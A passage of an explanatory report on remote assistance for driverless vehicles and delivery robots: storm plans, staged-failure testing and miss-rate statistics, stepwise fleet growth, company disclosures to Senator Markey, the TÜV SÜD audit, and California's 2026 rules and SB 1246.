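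**Running fewer robots** barely reduces deliveries in this storm, because two operators can keep only about 10 robots moving, however many are outside. If the company sends 24 of its 40 robots to park, nearly as many are moving as before, the average wait falls from 14 minutes to just over 2, and about 24 fewer robots stand in people's way. When its operators are too busy, Zoox also reduces the number of robotaxis available.

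**Withdrawing the fleet** is the right choice when even a few stopped robots could do serious harm, for instance by blocking an evacuation route. It has to start early, because each robot needs a way home and may ask for help on the journey. Parking in the nearest safe place is quicker. In the storm example, 18 robots are waiting within five minutes, so an alarm based on queue length would come too late. A weather warning would be a better trigger. In San Francisco, nearly four hours passed between the start of the power cut and the surge in requests. Waymo's staff had no automatic alert for a sudden rise in requests about dark traffic signals, but the company has since added one.

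Emergency services need a way to reach the company that does not depend on the same overloaded staff. Waymo told the hearing that the surge had also delayed answers on its hotline. KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures* reports that Waymo's incident manager, Sam Cooper, said the company now keeps a line of communication open for large events. The company has also set up a triage system for its operational problems. The city wants regulators to require emergency plans that grow with the size of each fleet. Waymo told the CPUC that the incident raised no safety or reliability issue for new rules to address.

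The delivery company could combine several of these remedies. When the weather service forecasts a storm, the company stops taking new orders, parks 24 robots on nearby wide pavements, and keeps the others off streets likely to flood. The third operator, who normally covers breaks, joins the other two. With three operators for the remaining 16 robots, about 12 robots keep moving, and a request waits about half a minute on average.

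## Testing the arrangement before adding robots

The delivery company's staffing, thresholds and storm plan are based on estimates, so it should test them before adding robots, starting where mistakes do no harm and finishing on real streets. Suppose the company now keeps three operators working at all times, with a fourth to cover breaks, and wants to know whether they can supervise 60 robots instead of 40.

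### Replays and simulated failures

The cheapest test uses recordings. The company runs old sensor data through its failure detector to see when the detector would call for help, and shows old help requests to operators who have not seen them. Experienced colleagues agree on the right answers in advance, without time pressure.

Testing only on past requests for help would make the detector look better than it is, so the company should add failures it learned about in other ways, such as customer complaints and damage found at the depot. The test should also include ordinary driving, to count false alarms, and exclude any case that engineers used to set the thresholds.

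A recording shows the original trip even if the operator draws a different path, so the second test uses a simulator. The simulated robot responds to each instruction, and engineers can safely test what happens when it mistakes a road for a wide pavement.

Testers should also send wrong answers on purpose and count how many the simulated robot acts on. McNamara writes that Waymo checks with every software release that its cars refuse unsafe paths as designed. False answers to factual questions need the same test, since the Waymo car in Austin illegally passed a school bus after receiving one.

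### Unannounced failures in live shifts

People who know they are being tested pay closer attention than they would in the fifth hour of a normal shift, so for the third test the company tells operators that it will stage failures but not when. A member of staff might lay a plastic sheet in front of a real robot, or an engineer might shift its position reading by ten metres. Someone stands beside the robot with a stop button, and the company doesn't stage failures near roads. It stages only two failures an hour among 80 real requests, so operators can't predict the next one.

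The robotaxi and lorry companies describe a different check in their letters to Senator Markey. Tesla audits selected sessions every week, and May Mobility's managers watch operators during live shifts and keep recordings of their screens. Aurora records each session from the moment an operator opens its assistance tool. Reviewers can find operators' wrong answers this way, but not cases where a vehicle should have asked for help and didn't, because those leave no session to review.

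### How many failures to stage

If the company stages 300 independent failures and every one leads to a request or an alert, it can be 95% confident that the true miss rate is below about 1%. If the rate were 1%, the chance of seeing no misses would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

In general, after *n* tests without a miss, the upper limit *p* solves

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

which gives roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large. A single miss raises the limit noticeably.

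| Failures staged | Misses | Upper limit on the miss rate (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

The limit applies only to failures like the staged ones, so it doesn't cover problems that nobody thought to stage. If the 300 staged failures consist of 50 each of six kinds, the limit for any one kind is about 6%. If they are 30 scenes repeated ten times each, the repeats may add little information, and the limit could be close to 10%.

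A 1% miss rate may also be too high. If robots actually need help 80 times an hour, operators will miss one robot in trouble every 75 minutes. That is tolerable on a wide pavement but not in a road. To support a claim that operators miss no more than one failure in 10,000, the company would have to stage about 30,000 failures without a miss. At two an hour, that would take more than three years of twelve-hour days. The company therefore cannot rely on operator testing to justify putting a robot in the road if the robot is unsafe there without an operator.

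### Overloading the queue and cutting the link

For the fourth test, the company parks most of its robots and sends simulated requests through the real dispatch program. Three operators can handle 180 requests an hour, so if the program receives 240 an hour, the backlog grows by one a minute. The company can see whether urgent requests still reach the front, how soon an alarm sounds, and whether anyone on duty knows they have the authority to park the fleet. Somebody should also call the emergency number during the test, since city dispatchers spent much of the San Francisco power cut on hold.

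The fifth test cuts the connection, first to one robot on a wide pavement. The cut should come at awkward moments, such as while the operator is driving or just after they have sent an answer. Engineers should also freeze the picture while status messages continue, and lengthen the delay gradually, because software detects a clean break more easily than a slow decline. Testers can compare their results with ISO 7856, a standard for remote support of low-speed automated vehicles, which includes requirements for delay, how often information is updated, and the error in distance that delay may cause (ISO, 2025).

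Then the company should cut off the whole control room. Nalevanko gives a fire drill as an example of when Zoox would need to move work to another centre, so a company could use its fire drills as tests. If the company has only one control room, all its delivery robots would have to complete their fallbacks, and the test would show how many end up blocking a ramp.

### Adding robots in steps

The company should raise the number of robots per operator only after these tests. The queue model, without the correction for stopped robots, predicts what three operators should expect.

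| Robots | Time each operator is busy | Average wait | Wait exceeded by the slowest 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 44% | 6.5 s | 1 min 44 s |
| 50 | 56% | 13 s | 2 min 33 s |
| 60 | 67% | 27 s | 3 min 48 s |

At 60 robots, the average wait is still under half a minute, but more than one request an hour waits nearly four minutes or longer. If the measured waits at 50 robots are much longer than predicted, the company should find out why before going to 60. Requests may be arriving in clusters, or operators may be slowing down as they get busier.

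Each step could last two weeks and should include wet weather and the busiest evening. In two weeks of twelve-hour days, 50 robots send about 17,000 requests, so the slowest 1% is about 170 requests, which is enough to study. The company should not change the software or open a new district during a step, because it then could not tell which change had caused a problem.

The company should write down in advance what would make it step back. For example, it could return to the previous number of robots if

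- a robot carries out a wrong answer that puts someone in danger,
- a robot stands in a road for more than a minute,
- the slowest 1% of requests wait more than five minutes over a week, or
- more than one of 300 staged failures goes unnoticed.

A single event triggers either of the first two conditions, because waiting for enough events to estimate a reliable rate would put more people in danger. Stepping back means parking ten robots, which takes about an hour, while training more operators takes weeks.

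### What to measure

Each measure below can improve while the service gets worse, so the company has to read them together.

| Measure | How to find it | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per robot-hour | Logs, counting only working robots | Falls if robots stop asking when they should |
| Share of requests that were needed | Delay some answers to robots in safe places and see which free themselves | Rises if a higher threshold hides real needs |
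| Missed needs | Staged failures, complaints and visits | Complaints reveal only what somebody noticed |
| Slowest 1% of answers | Time from request to answer | Mixes long queues with hard problems |
| Wrong answers | A second operator reviews a random sample | Both may misread the same poor picture |
| Wrong answers the robot carried out | Compare those answers with what the robot did | Too few for a reliable rate |
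| Time stopped in a bad place | Robot positions and a map of ramps and crossings | Misses places the map leaves out |

Averages hide the cases that matter most. If operators answer 79 requests in 20 seconds each and leave one robot on a wheelchair ramp for ten minutes, the average wait is 27 seconds. If the error rate is 0.5% on ordinary questions but 10% on the one question in 20 that concerns wet cement, the overall rate is about 1%.

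Counting the wrong answers that robots carried out separates operators' mistakes from failures of the software's checks. At 80 requests an hour, a 1% error rate produces about ten wrong answers in a twelve-hour day. The robots might refuse eight of these and carry out two. If a software update weakens the checks, they might carry out six, even though the operators make no more mistakes than before.

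### What companies disclose

Outsiders can see almost none of these figures for robotaxis. The first finding from the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey was that all seven companies refused to say how often operators intervene. Waymo does have the figures. McNamara writes that the company tracks requests by city, time of day and mileage to plan its staffing.

The companies give several reasons for secrecy. McNamara says the numbers would show competitors how Waymo's engineering is progressing and how the company plans to grow. DuPuis argues that May Mobility's rate changes quickly and that companies have no standard way of counting, so comparisons could mislead. James Owens writes in Nuro's letter that a detailed public answer could create security weaknesses, compromise privacy or reveal confidential information. Steakley cites trade secrets, and Interiano offers Markey's staff a private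 briefing.

DuPuis has a point about comparisons, because a company whose cars request help as a precaution would look worse than one whose cars fail to request it. That is a reason to agree on definitions and to publish how often cars needed help but didn't request it, alongside the number of requests. Competitive harm is a reason to delay publication or give the figures to a regulator in confidence. The security argument is much stronger for withholding network designs than for withholding a yearly count of requests.

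Crash reports fill part of the gap. Waymo and Zoox say they do not ask NHTSA to keep their crash descriptions confidential, and Nalevanko writes that Zoox's would include any role its operators played. The reports would not include wrong answers that did not lead to a crash.

### What the TÜV SÜD audit covered

Waymo's main independent evidence is TÜV SÜD's audit of its remote assistance, which Waymo (2025) announced that November. The auditors visited a control room and reviewed training and, McNamara adds, cybersecurity. They measured Waymo against the best practice for remote assistance published by the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC), an industry programme linked to SAE.

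That standard is fairly general. SAE International's 25-page *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023) covers training, outlines how to give assistance, and lists examples of what might trigger a request and what data an operator might use. Companies that are judged by the standard also helped write it. Interiano says Aurora led the effort to define remote assistance as distinct from remote control.

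This kind of audit can show that a company has sound procedures and that its staff follow them while the auditors are there. Neither of Waymo's accounts of the audit includes a rate of missed requests or wrong answers, or the times taken by the slowest answers. McNamara mentions a visit to one of Waymo's four facilities. Following the best practice did not prevent an overloaded queue during the San Francisco power cut a month after the announcement, or a harmful answer in the school bus incident less than two months after it.

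In *Waymo denies using remote drivers after Senate testimony goes viral*, the safety expert Philip Koopman says there is no continuing independent oversight to confirm that Waymo's operations match its claims. An auditor could provide some of that oversight by choosing when to stage failures during live shifts and publishing the results every year.

The consortium has since extended its guidance. SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors* (2026), published in August, covers how companies train, qualify and assess remote assistants, and the human factors that affect their performance. TÜV SÜD could not use it in its audit, which came earlier.

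### California's rules

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) went further than the companies' voluntary practices by adopting new rules on 28 April 2026. Remote drivers need a special permit, while remote assistants need only a valid driver's licence, according to the law firm Sidley's summary, *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The first proposal would have required a permit for both. The emergency-response provisions took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Autonomous vehicle regulations establishing oversight and enforcement requirements*.

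On 30 September, the governor signed another law, SB 1246, which applies from 1 July 2028. GovBuddy's *SB 1246* (2026) reproduces its text. The table compares the main duties of companies that run vehicles with no human driver inside. Heavy lorries are exempt from some of the emergency-response duties.

| | Rules in 2026 | Added from July 2028 |
|---|---|---|
| Staffing | Enough people to answer the emergency line on time | Enough operators to respond "immediately", and network capacity for the busiest moment the company has planned for |
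| Response time | 30 seconds to answer emergency officials, and two minutes to direct the fleet away from an area | Immediate dispatch of local staff to a blocked or crashed vehicle, with state guidelines on arrival times |
| Qualification | A permit for remote drivers and a driver's licence for remote assistants | Remote drivers must be in the United States and hold a licence valid in California |
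| Reporting | Crashes, immobilised vehicles, system failures and mileage | Quarterly records of local staff's response times and of obstructions, with public statistics for each company |

SB 1246 does not define "immediately" in seconds. If the duty covers a car's own requests for help, and those requests arrive at random, no staffing level can meet it every time. In the delivery fleet, about 1 request in 400 would wait even with six operators for 40 robots. A rule that 99% of requests be answered within a set time would be easier to test and harder to dispute.

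The law's binding section also requires only remote drivers to be in the United States, although its opening findings call for this of anyone who gives a vehicle remote input. Waymo's operators in the Philippines could therefore continue, because they advise cars without driving them. Markey's office objects that they hold Philippine driving licences, not American ones. The licence rule for remote assistants matters more to Waymo than to its competitors, whose operators nearly all hold American licences.

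The reporting rules leave a larger gap. The DMV has stopped collecting reports of "disengagements", in which a test driver or the system switched off the driving software. Companies now report immobilised vehicles instead, including how many minutes each one stood still and whether it blocked an emergency crew. California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) defines an immobilised vehicle as a driverless vehicle that stops in a traffic lane and moves again only when somebody retrieves it or drives it, on the spot or remotely. A stop does not count if a remote assistant frees the car by suggesting a path, even after 20 minutes. Most of the stops in the San Francisco power cut would not count, because the cars eventually drove on by themselves. SB 1246 will not require companies to report how often operators help either,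 so it will not produce the figure Markey asked for.

California does require companies to expand in steps, but it bases the steps on miles driven. A company must log 50,000 test miles with a driver aboard before it can test ordinary cars without one, and 500,000 for heavy lorries. The DMV can now also order a company to cut its fleet, area or hours. Before 2026 it could only suspend or revoke a permit, so when Cruise's cars were blocking emergency crews in August 2023, officials had to persuade the company to halve its fleet.

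SB 1246 also lets a court impose fines of up to $5,000 for each failure to send local staff or to warn a city about a fleetwide breakdown, and up to $10,000 for each vehicle that interferes with emergency work for more than 30 minutes after officials ask for someone to come. The Office of Senator Dave Cortese's *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles* cites a driverless car stranded near a grass fire outside Redwood City in August 2025. A highway patrol officer took about 30 minutes to get into the car and move it, so the delay might have been just too short for the larger fine.

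### Federal bills and other countries

The United States has no federal standards for remote assistance. When Senator Edward J. Markey published his report on 31 March 2026, his office promised a bill on operators' location and qualifications, latency and reporting (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He appears not to have introduced it by early October. His AV Safety Data Act, introduced in the Senate in January 2026, would make companies report mileage, unplanned stops and injuries. In July, Representative Kevin Mullin announced a bill on emergency hotlines and training for first responders, according to KQED's *‘Waymo’ Coordination Needed*.

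Other countries regulate different parts of the arrangement. Since December 2025, Germany's remote-driving ordinance (Straßenverkehr-Fernlenk-Verordnung) has allowed approved companies to drive vehicles remotely on public roads in a five-year trial. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for licensed operators to oversee journeys with nobody in charge inside the vehicle, but leaves most of the detailed requirements to later regulations.

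China's transport ministry set a fixed ratio in its December 2023 guidelines, which call for at least one remote safety officer for every three driverless taxis. Pony.ai and WeRide have since reported far more vehicles per operator, which suggests that local authorities allow exceptions or that the companies count differently. An inspector can check a ratio by counting people and vehicles, but the ratio doesn't reflect how often the vehicles need help. At three delivery robots per operator, the company would need 14 operators for its 40 robots, and they would be busy about 10% of the time. But three vehicles that need help every two minutes could overload a single operator.
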